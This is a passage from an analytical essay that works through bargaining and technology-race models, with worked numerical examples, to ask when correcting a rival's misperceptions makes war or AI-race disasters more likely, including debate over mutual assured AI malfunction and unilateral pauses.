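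He also concludes that threats succeed more often against targets with a reputation for resolve, because coercers ask them for less. This is true only if the reputation is strong enough. With the original numbers, if 20% of targets are tough, the coercer asks for 0.8 and war follows 20% of the time. If 40% are tough, it still asks for 0.8 and war follows 40% of the time. It lowers its demand to 0.6, which avoids war altogether, only when at least half are tough.

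### When a correction loses half its benefit

The next two examples are invented. In the first, A demands a share p + d of something B holds, where p is A's chance of winning a war and d is how much A asks for beyond that. War would cost A c. A doesn't know what war would cost B, only that every amount between 0 and C is equally likely. With probability u, B underestimates A's chance of winning by m.

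If B judges A correctly, it expects 1 − p from a war, minus the cost of fighting. Accepting the demand leaves it with 1 − p − d. It therefore refuses whenever war would cost it less than d. If B underestimates A, it expects m more from fighting, so it refuses whenever war would cost it less than d + m. The overall chance of war is

(d + um) / C

as long as d + m is no larger than C.

A gets p + d if B accepts and p − c if they fight. Its expected result is therefore

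p + d − (d + c)(d + um) / C

and this is highest when

d = (C − c − um) / 2

which makes the chance of war

(C − c + um) / (2C)

Let C be 0.5, c be 0.1 and m be 0.2, and suppose there is a 50% chance that B underestimates A. A's best choice of d is 0.15, and the chance of war is 50%. Then B learns how strong A is, so u falls to zero. If A kept d at 0.15, the chance of war would fall to 30%. But asking for more is now less risky, so A raises d to 0.20, and the chance of war falls only to 40%.

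Removing B's error lowers the chance of war by um/C, but A then demands more, which cancels exactly half of that reduction. The share is half whatever the numbers are, as long as the formulas hold.

B does worse on average after it learns the truth. Its average loss, measured against the 1 − p it could expect from a costless war, rises from about 0.148 to 0.160. If B had underestimated A, it gains a little because it avoids some wars it would have regretted. If B had judged A correctly, it loses more, because A was cautious while B might have been mistaken and now demands more.

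### When a correction makes war more likely

In the second example, A can ask for only 0.6 or 0.8, and war is worth 0.4 to A. Every B accepts 0.6. If A asks for 0.8, every B that underestimates A refuses, as do 30% of the Bs that judge A correctly. The arithmetic is the same as in the illustration of Sechser's model, so A asks for 0.8 only if the chance of refusal is below 50%.

| Chance that B underestimates A | Chance that B would refuse 0.8 | A's expected result from asking for 0.8 | What A asks for | Chance of war |
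|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 0.568 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 30% | 51% | 0.596 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 20% | 44% | 0.624 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 10% | 37% | 0.652 | 0.8 | 37% |
| 0% | 30% | 0.680 | 0.8 | 30% |

When B has a 40% chance of underestimating A, A plays safe and there is no war. If better information cuts that chance to 10%, A asks for 0.8 and the chance of war rises to 37%. Even if B's error disappears, the chance of war is still 30%.

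Correcting B's underestimation of A makes war more likely only when the share of Bs that underestimate A falls from above about 29% to below it. A correction from 40% to 30% changes nothing, and one from 20% to 10% makes war less likely. Stopping just below 29% is the worst outcome, because A has become bold while many Bs still underestimate it.

The risk of war rises overall when A's larger demand causes more refusals than the correction prevents. In the first example, B's better judgement lowered the chance of war by 20 points and A's larger demand raised it by 10. In the second, every B was already willing to accept 0.6, so there were no wars to prevent and A's larger demand could only raise the risk. A correction is therefore most dangerous when the error prevents war by making the other side cautious.

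### Can A ask for something in between?

The jump from 0.6 to 0.8 is partly an artefact of allowing only two demands. Suppose A has an even chance of winning, and war reduces A's payoff by 0.1, the payoff of 30% of Bs by 0.2 and that of the other Bs by 0.3. Any B that underestimates A puts A's chance of winning at 40%. These assumptions reproduce every figure in the table.

Now suppose A can also ask for 0.7. B refuses this only if it has the lower war cost and underestimates A. If the error is equally common among both kinds of B, B refuses 12% of the time when 40% of Bs are mistaken and 3% of the time when 10% are. A does best by asking for 0.7 in either case, so the correction reduces the chance of war from 12% to 3%.

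It therefore matters how often real disputes allow a middle demand. Fearon thinks they usually do, because states can offer payments or link one issue to another. He suspects that when an issue is all or nothing, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the issue itself.

A jump can still occur when A has a full range of demands. Suppose B's error in the first example is twice as large, so that m is 0.4. If 80% of Bs underestimate A, A does best to ask for only a little more than p, with d at 0.04, and the chance of war is 72%. If only 70% of Bs underestimate A, A does better to stop tailoring its demand to them and choose the one that suits the Bs that judge A correctly. A then raises d to 0.20, every mistaken B refuses, and the chance of war rises to 82%.

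This can happen in the first example whenever m is more than 0.3, which is half of C + c. Removing the error completely would still reduce the chance of war to 40%. So when errors are large, a small correction may do harm even though a complete one would help.

### Does A know that B has changed its mind?

A raises its demand because it thinks B now sees its strength, whether or not B actually does. The table again uses the first example's original numbers, where m is 0.2 and B initially has an even chance of underestimating A.

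| Does B still have an even chance of underestimating A? | What does A believe about this? | A's choice of d | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | That B does | 0.15 | 50% |
| No | That B no longer does | 0.20 | 40% |
| No | That B still does | 0.15 | 30% |
| Yes | That B no longer does | 0.20 | 60% |

The safest outcome is for B to learn the truth without A noticing. The most dangerous is for A to think it has convinced B of its strength when it hasn't. In the second example, A would then ask for 0.8 while 40% of Bs still underestimated it, and the chance of war would be 58%.

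Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, use separate terms for these problems. "Mistrust" is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, and "misperception" is an imperfect view of what it has done. "Misunderstanding" is uncertainty about what the adversary believes, including its beliefs about one's own beliefs. In these terms, B's underestimation of A is a form of mistrust, and A's ignorance of whether B has learned is a misunderstanding.

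The later version of *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) gives the example of allegations of German atrocities early in the First World War, which contributed to the war's escalation in a way the German side did not understand well. Conversely, a government that stages a display of strength and wrongly assumes that its rival understood the message may raise its demands too soon.

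Secrecy can't reliably preserve the full benefit either. A often reveals its strength itself, so it at least knows it has tried to inform B. Even if B learns from its own spies, A may infer from B's more careful behaviour that something has changed.

### What if A is the one that is wrong?

By contrast, correcting the side that makes the demand can lower the chance of war. Suppose B judges A correctly, but A underestimates B's resolve. A thinks war could cost B anything up to 0.7, when the true maximum is 0.5. A sets d at 0.30, expecting a 43% chance of war, but the real chance is 60%. Once A learns the truth, it lowers d to 0.20 and the chance of war falls to 40%.

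Nothing offsets this benefit, because B can only accept or refuse and so cannot exploit A's new caution. The benefit can be even larger if A can make only two demands, such as 0.6 and 0.8. If A thinks 30% of Bs would refuse 0.8 when 60% actually would, it demands 0.8 and faces a 60% chance of war. After learning the true figure, it demands 0.6 and there is no war.

Sechser gives a real example of such a demand. In 1939, Stalin wanted territory from Finland to protect Leningrad and believed the Finns would not dare to resist. He softened his demands only slightly, the Finns refused them, and the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Sechser thinks Stalin might have reconsidered had he foreseen the war's losses.

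Correcting A's underestimate of B's resolve may embolden B only if B has demands to make, as both sides usually do in a rivalry between great powers. When A learns that B is more resolute than it thought, A lowers its demands, but B may raise its own elsewhere. An accurate warning can therefore make A more careful and B bolder. Their demands then act as strategic substitutes, meaning that one side demands more when the other demands less.

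When both sides make demands, there is a further danger that each will commit to accepting only certain settlements before it knows what the other will insist on. Even if both choose sensibly given what they know, there may be no settlement that satisfies both commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* discusses this danger for AI systems. The models in which one side makes a single demand and the other answers it leave this danger out.

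The direction of the error also matters. When B overestimates A's chance of winning, correcting the error can make war more likely even though A demands less. Suppose that half of Bs overestimate A's chance by 0.2. A exploits their fear by setting d at 0.25, and the chance of war is 30%. When these Bs learn the truth, A lowers d to 0.20, but the chance of war rises to 40% because Bs that used to give way now refuse.

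### What if showing strength also adds to it?

In the examples so far, A's strength stays the same and only beliefs about it change. But governments often show strength by moving troops or building weapons, which also makes them stronger. Suppose A corrects B's error in the first example with a military build-up that raises A's chance of winning by 0.10. A's total demand, p + d, then rises by 0.15, of which 0.05 comes from B's corrected belief and 0.10 from A's greater strength. If the build-up leaves the costs of war unchanged, the chance of war is 40%, the same as with information alone, but B has to give up more to avoid it.

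Slantchev (2005) builds a model around this double effect in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. One state holds a territory and decides how much to spend on mobilising its forces. A challenger then decides whether to mobilise too, and only the challenger knows how much it values the territory. If it mobilises, the holder either gives way or resists. If the holder resists, the challenger either attacks or backs down. Each side pays for its mobilisation whatever happens, and its chance of winning depends on how much it has mobilised compared with the other.

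In most models of coercion, a more resolute state gets more but runs a greater risk of war. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, find broadly this pattern when they treat nuclear crises as contests in which each side raises the risk until one backs down. They add that this may be too simple, because states also use limited coercive measures that affect the political outcome as well as the risk.

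Slantchev finds that the usual pattern can fail when states choose how strong to be. In one of his numerical examples, the holder values the territory at 0.6, and the challenger's value could be anything from 0 to 1. War costs the holder 0.2 and the challenger 0.01, on top of what each spends on mobilising. The holder does best by spending 0.25 on mobilising, and the outcome then depends on the challenger.

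| How much the challenger values the territory | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | Doesn't mobilise | The holder keeps the territory |
| 0.36 to 0.55 | Mobilises enough to fight well | War |
| Above 0.55 | Mobilises 0.50 | The holder gives way |

The most determined challengers get the territory without a war, because they spend enough to make resistance hopeless. War comes from moderately determined challengers, who care enough to fight but not enough to pay for overwhelming force. The chance of war is 19% overall and 30% once the challenger has mobilised.

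If war would cost the challenger 0.35 instead, the holder spends only 0.07 on forces, and there is no war. But the holder gives up the territory 67% of the time, sometimes to a challenger that is bluffing. The holder could spend enough to expose every bluff, but the extra forces would cost more than they were worth.

Better information can also prevent a war by making the holder press harder, so more aggression doesn't necessarily mean more net risk. Suppose war costs the challenger 0.01 and it values the territory at 0.5. If the holder knows this, it spends about 0.37 and the challenger backs down. If it doesn't know, it spends only 0.25, partly because many of the challengers it might face would value the territory less, and the two sides fight.

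In Slantchev's model, displays of force can still lead to war. Both sides can mobilise until each prefers war to giving way, and they then fight even though each knows the other's threat is real. A credible threat prevents war only if it makes fighting unattractive enough for the other side, so correcting every doubt about resolve is not always enough.

### What would a limit on demands change?

A correction would keep its full benefit if A couldn't respond by asking for more. In the first example, suppose A and B agree, when B learns the truth, that A may ask for no more than p + 0.15. The chance of war then falls to 30%, and both sides do better than before the correction.

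| | A's expected gain beyond p | B's average loss from 1 − p | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before B learns the truth | 0.025 | 0.148 | 50% |
| B learns the truth, no limit | 0.080 | 0.160 | 40% |
| B learns the truth, with a limit | 0.075 | 0.128 | 30% |

A loses very little under the limit, because extra wars would wipe out most of what it would gain by asking for more. In the second example, A gives up more. A limit of 0.6 prevents war altogether, but when 10% of Bs underestimate A, A could expect 0.652 without the limit. A might reasonably want something in return, such as a limit on B's demands.

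If both states make demands, a limit on both also keeps the underestimated side from becoming bolder, whichever side that is. A limit on A alone doesn't restrain B if A learns that B is more resolute than it thought, because A would lower its demands even without the limit and B would still be free to raise its own.

A limit helps only if B believes it will last. Sechser shows why by adding a possible second dispute to his model. A weak target that concedes reveals that it is weak, so the coercer will make another large demand. If the second dispute is worth half as much to both sides as the first, the most a weak target will give up in the first dispute falls from 0.8 to 0.7. He concludes that a coercer is more likely to succeed if it can convincingly promise not to make further demands.

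Promises of restraint in an AI race, which Patell and Guest study, raise the same problem. In an earlier game by Fearon, a defender tries to show that it would fight if challenged. Patell and Guest model the problem by reversing that game, so that a state tries to show that it would hold back.

Their model covers whether the rival attacks but leaves out how much either side demands short of war. Other models of AI races leave out demands too. Tan studies when to deploy a system, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* examines how developers divide their resources between performance and safety. It cites earlier work in which a developer that overestimates a rival puts too much into performance, while one that learns it is far behind may drop out. There doesn't seem to be a model yet in which one AI power makes a demand and the other decides whether to refuse, so the case for this effect in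 AI races relies on models of other disputes.

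## Does this effect arise in AI races?

In the bargaining models, a side that stops underestimating its rival becomes more careful, and the rival may then demand more. Whether this happens in an AI race depends on what the states have misjudged. A state can be wrong about how capable its rival's AI is, or about how willing its rival is to stop an AI project by force. Correcting a mistake about capability can make a race more dangerous, but for a different reason. Mistakes about a rival's willingness to use force are much closer to the mistakes in the models.

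### Why AI strength is hard to judge

Satellite images and public records give a government a fair idea of how much computing power its rival's data centres contain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that algorithms are much harder to assess from a distance, especially once developers keep their most advanced systems for internal use. Two countries with equally large data centres could therefore have AI systems of very different capability. A spy inside the rival's leading project would remove much of the uncertainty.

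Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that states also can't easily demonstrate an AI capability, partly because they have good reasons to keep it secret. Even the engineers who build these systems struggle to trace how the systems reach an answer. Most work for private companies, so a government may not fully know its own side's capabilities either.

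Such uncertainty can drive a race by itself. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein, who later said with regret that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as a new biological weapon or an advanced AI system. Each state starts with a random capability, x, between zero and a maximum, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is x − s, so more safety means lower performance. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

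A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins and the technology works, it gets 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. At the highest level of enmity, η = 1, a state thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The better performer doesn't always win. If the two performances are k1 and k2, State 1's chance of winning is

e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2))

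where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. This term describes how reliably a lead brings victory, not how much power the victor gets. If m is zero, the race is a coin toss. If m is very large, the slightest lead is enough.

Decisiveness determines how much a state gains by cutting safety. The payoffs imply that two states that know they are exactly level will each choose a safety of 2/(mη), capped at 1. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

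| Decisiveness, m | Chance of winning with a performance 0.2 better | Safety that level rivals choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 0.74 | 26% |
| 6 | 77% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.11 | 89% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and to rise as this becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they put far more money into building it.

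It isn't obvious where AI falls on this scale. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage believe that a small lead in automating AI research will soon grow into a large one. If they are right, m is high. If a laggard can overtake the leader with one good idea, m is lower.

### What disclosure does

The model has three information settings: capabilities are unknown (neither state knows its own or its rival's), private (each state knows only its own) or public (each state knows its own and its rival's).

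Suppose that the better performer is certain to win, enmity (η) is 0.9 and capabilities (x) range from 0 to 2. In the private setting, the formulas give a state a safety of x/(1 + η), whoever its rival is. A state with a capability of 1.5 therefore chooses a safety of 0.79.

If capabilities become public and this state learns that its rival has only 0.5, it can make its technology completely safe and still win. But if the rival has 1.4, the state cuts its safety to 0.11. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1, which is the highest level at which the laggard has no incentive to overtake it. To match the leader's performance when the rival has 1.4, the laggard would have to reduce its own safety to about 0.01, and winning with technology that dangerous would be worth no more to it than losing.

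Disclosure therefore calms rivals who learn they are far apart in capability and alarms those who learn they are close. Averaged over every possible pair of rivals in this example, the chance of disaster is 30% when capabilities are private and 38% when they are public. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, the figures would be 65% and 63%, so even in a completely decisive race, disclosure isn't always the riskier choice.

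Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in an earlier model that public information could be more dangerous than private information, but they assumed that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the result can reverse when luck plays a larger part. In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, the riskier setting switches from private to public as decisiveness (m), the degree to which performance rather than luck determines the winner, rises to 6. As decisiveness falls, rivals who know they are level quickly become more careful. Caution grows much more slowly in the private setting, where weak states that don't know how far behind they are keep taking risks.

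By this reasoning, governments should disclose their capabilities early in a field's development and be more cautious about disclosing them near the finish. This is difficult to apply to AI because rivals have the most reason to worry about each other's progress when the finish seems near.

Unknown capabilities never make a race more dangerous than private ones do. In the example with capabilities of up to 2, neither state takes any risk when capabilities are unknown, because a state that may already be ahead gains little by cutting safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the unknown setting as a limiting case, since real governments know something about their own programmes.

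They also consider a version in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. This raises the risk in every setting. Weaker states, which tend to cut safety most, matter more, and each state receives only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version probably suits AI better, because developers run powerful systems long before anyone has won.

### Correcting a mistake about capability

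Governments may also be confident but wrong about a rival's capability. In the completely decisive race, suppose B has a capability of 1.5 and thinks A has 0.5, when A has 1.4 and knows about B's mistake. B feels safe enough to take no risks, so A can win while keeping its own safety just below 0.9, and the chance of disaster is about 10%. If B learns the truth, both states cut safety and the chance of disaster rises to 89%.

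Overestimating a rival has the opposite effect. If B thinks that A has 1.4 when A really has 0.5, B cuts its safety to 0.11 to beat a rival that could never have caught it. The danger disappears once B learns the true value. These numbers are extreme because the race is completely decisive, but the change would go in the same direction in a less decisive race.

Here, unlike in the coercion models, B becomes more reckless when it stops underestimating A. This gives A a reason to cut safety too, because cuts in safety are strategic complements in this model. So underestimation can keep a technology race safe, and correcting it does harm by frightening the side that underestimated its rival rather than by emboldening the rival.

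The Cold War offers a partial example. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. Afterwards he revived the struggling American programme, and the United States put up its first satellite four months after Sputnik.

In the missile race of the same years, the Americans made the opposite mistake. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed him. When Washington discovered its error in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an honest disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the Americans kept building after they learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so knowing that it is far ahead may restrain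 a country less than the model suggests.

### A laggard with something to lose

The states in that model make a single choice, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) they can wait and learn. In each period, a state may deploy the most powerful technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. Its knowledge grows by chance, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Each state always knows the other's level. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is enmity, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

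In a simplified case, a laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys its cruder technology now, it has a 50% chance of ending the race, either in victory or in disaster. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of disaster is below half of the laggard's enmity, e. With enmity at 0.6, the laggard would accept an almost 30% chance of disaster, and with enmity at 0.3, almost 15%.

Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard is most dangerous when it hates losing and has a decent chance of winning if it takes risks. A race with such a laggard can be more dangerous than one between equals. This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find that evenly matched rivals are the most reckless. The results differ because a laggard that catches up in the draft model has also learned something about safety, so it can get the same performance from a version it understands better and has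 less need to take risks. If the laggard minds losing only moderately, or has little chance of winning even if it takes risks, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up.

Higher enmity never reduces the risk in either model. The effect of a gap between the rivals is less predictable, so it is hard to say what openness would do. It could help a desperate laggard catch up and become less desperate, or it could give a hopeless laggard enough chance of winning to make it dangerous.

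Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful technology if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, and neither uses it if the chance is above about 20%. Safety research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would make the race more dangerous, because both states would start using a technology they had avoided. A larger improvement would help. This complicates the argument that sharing safety research is harmless, though the effect mostly disappears when enmity is so high that the states would use the dangerous technology anyway.

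### When a lead invites an attack

Neither model lets a state attack its rival's programme. This omission matters most when disclosure shows that one state is far ahead. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the state that is behind then competes less and the danger falls, but a real state in that position might look for another way to stop the leader. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that states would probably be less likely to go to war if they knew more about each other's AI, but acknowledges that what a state learns could also alarm it.

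Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios in which AGI could tempt a state into a preventive war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. A plausible reason for the difference is that a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose, while a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly must rely on a forecast.

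The risk depends on what leaders believe. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) sees a dilemma in the RAND research. Most people would want governments to understand how powerful AI might become, but leaders who believe it could become that powerful may also see more reason to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary read in an Argentine repost, says uncertainty could either strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure.

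Talk of attacks has now entered public debate. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) suggested strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first, and that critics widely called the idea reckless. The entry apparently refers to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of how AGI could shape competition between the United States and China. An AI system wrote the entry, so it is weak evidence of what CNAS recommended. But Chinese officials may well read such headlines, which can change what they expect from Washington.

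### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of attack could keep the peace. One state's superintelligence would threaten all the others, whether or not that state could control it, so other states would disable the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this would not openly bid for superintelligence. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

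"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. A state trying to stop a rival's project would start with espionage and covert sabotage. If these failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres or a wider conflict.

MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because it relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is complete rather than the threat of retaliating after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

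Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states would have to work to maintain the standoff. They want rivals to spell out the steps they would take to escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Each side's readiness to act should be common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. They would put large data centres far from cities and have states agree not to fortify them, by analogy with the 1972 treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles. They also want states to be open enough about their projects, possibly through inspections, for a rival to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service.

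### Would the threat work?

Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that AI systems might go from automating AI research to superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this process takes months or years in most projections, and that bad intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the motive to attack would exist anyway. But a state that has prepared an attack and promised to act on certain warning signs is more likely to attack on a false alarm.

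It is also unclear what the warning sign should be. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a nuclear strike is a distinct event, whereas an AI project becomes dangerous by degrees. A state could gradually enlarge its data centres and training runs without giving its rival an obvious moment to intervene. Lonergan similarly doubts that AI development can be deterred. She thinks deterring particular military uses of AI is more realistic, though threats to energy supplies, chips or data centres might still influence a rival.

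Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, AI research that runs entirely without people. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney makes the same point with Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Vague threats can deter, but the cyber example is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the American power grid.

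Even a believable threat of sabotage may not persuade a state to give up its project. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful because the builder would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it promises less than deterring every state from starting.

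Wildeford and Delaney question whether any country could get far enough ahead to justify an attack, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. They also doubt that MAIM could match nuclear deterrence, because states might not retaliate reliably or know who had sabotaged them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat of sabotage requires neither reliable retaliation nor knowing who did it, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur might be. Even if they are right, a government that blames the wrong country for sabotage could still start a war with it.

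Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for MAIM into three steps and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones hold.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | About 70% |
| China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

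Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development as its supporters expect. The same estimates give about a 17% chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China acts and the United States doesn't back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a threat that is quite likely to be carried out could still fail to produce a stable standoff.

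*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Hendrycks and Khoja see less conflict between the two approaches. They argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, so deterrence may have to come first.

### Who becomes bolder?

Most proposals for stabilising MAIM try to keep governments from underestimating a rival's willingness to carry out its threats. A government that thinks its rival is bluffing may go ahead with a project and provoke an attack. Delaney sees a particular risk of this with China, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Clearer red lines would make the builder more careful, as intended. The coercion models suggest that what the threatening state would do next also matters.

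In an invented example, Beijing threatens to sabotage American AI projects that exceed a limit. It can choose a narrow limit on only fully automated AI research or a broad one on all large training runs. For Beijing, American compliance is worth 6 with the narrow limit and 8 with the broad one, and a clash is worth 4. Washington underestimates Beijing's resolve until Beijing makes its threat clear.

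| | Chance that Washington defies the narrow limit | Chance that Washington defies the broad limit | Beijing's better choice | Chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threat is clear | 20% | 65% | Narrow, worth 5.6 against 5.4 | 20% |
| After the threat is clear | 5% | 30% | Broad, worth 6.8 against 5.9 | 30% |

Washington becomes more willing to comply with either limit. If Beijing kept demanding only the narrow limit, the chance of a clash would fall from 20% to 5%. But Beijing now does better by demanding the broad limit, and the chance rises to 30%. Whether a clash becomes more likely depends on how often Washington would defy the broad limit once it believes the threat. If it would do so only 15% of the time, Beijing would still demand the broad limit, but the chance of a clash would be below the original 20%.

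No published work on AI deterrence seems to make this argument. It is an inference, and the existing literature supports only parts of it. Delaney says China would be less likely to sabotage American projects if it expected a forceful American response. It follows that China would be more likely to sabotage them if it expected Washington to give way, but Delaney doesn't connect this with clearer red lines.

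Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat to support further demands. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes it as leverage for demanding inspections, and Hendrycks and Khoja think greater transparency could help states enforce earlier and more precise red lines. They count this as an advantage, and it would be one if the new demands made everyone safer and the builder accepted them. They don't consider whether demands might grow faster than the builder's willingness to comply.

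Delaney describes something closer to the effect, but with the roles reversed. He lists measures for people who would rather see the United States race ahead than give in to sabotage, including a credible American promise of severe retaliation. If Beijing has underestimated Washington's resolve, such a promise makes Beijing more careful about sabotage and Washington freer to race. He presents this as a policy choice, not a side effect of better information, but the behaviour is the same as in the coercion models. The total danger could rise or fall, because a war over sabotage would be less likely but an accident in a faster race would be more likely.

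The effect could be weaker in AI races than in territorial disputes. A state that threatens sabotage only because it fears for its survival may have no further demands once the dangerous project stops. If each side can sabotage the other, the threatening state also has to consider what limits its rival could impose on it. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects. But a government that first makes threats in self-defense may find that they also work in disputes over trade or Taiwan. Better information about its resolve would make those threats more believable too.

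A clear red line might restrain the threatening state as well. If Beijing has publicly named one forbidden activity, a later demand for more is easy to recognise, and other countries may blame Beijing for any crisis that follows. Lonergan, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, writes that a deterrent threat has to include reassurance that the other side won't suffer if it complies. In the example, a promise to stop at the narrow limit would keep the chance of a clash at 5%. Beijing would have to make that promise as believable as its threat, even though it now has more to gain by breaking it.

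## What can a state gain by stepping back alone?

A state that steps back alone asks for nothing in return, so its rival has no demand to refuse. But the rival may misread the step or use the time to catch up. The simplest such step is a pause, which requires the leading state to know how fast its rival would close the gap.

### A race between a leader and a follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the period in which AI takes over AI research. It starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Over this period capability, F, rises from 0 to 1, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. The leader's progress per month is

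φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is its computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it spends on making its models more capable. Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the speed. φ(F) is how productive research is with the models available, and it rises tenfold along the way. Progress therefore accelerates, with the first half of the scale taking about 15 months and the second half about three.

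Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The leader normally spends 5% of its computing power on it and gains about one unit a year. The hazard, or chance of a catastrophe per month, is

[h(F) + k(F) × progress per month] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having systems of capability F in use, and k(F) reflects the danger of training stronger systems whose properties nobody knows yet. Each unit of S cuts both by about 63%. A leader that pauses stops training stronger systems, so only the danger from existing ones remains, and that danger falls as S grows. Gan chose numbers that give a single developer a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, with three quarters of that danger coming in the last three months.

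The follower starts six months behind and never slows down. Its progress per month is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The δ term represents diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap shrinks.

### Why a six-month lead can last a year

An example with constant speeds shows the effect of diffusion. Suppose the leader is six units ahead and the follower advances one unit a month, 0.8 of it from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader stopped and the follower kept up that speed, it would catch up in six months. But once the gap has shrunk to three units, diffusion brings only 0.4 a month and the follower's speed falls to 0.6. Towards the end it has little except its own research, and it draws level after about 12 months. Gan's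 formula for this time is

ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. In the example, u is 4 and δ is 0.133.

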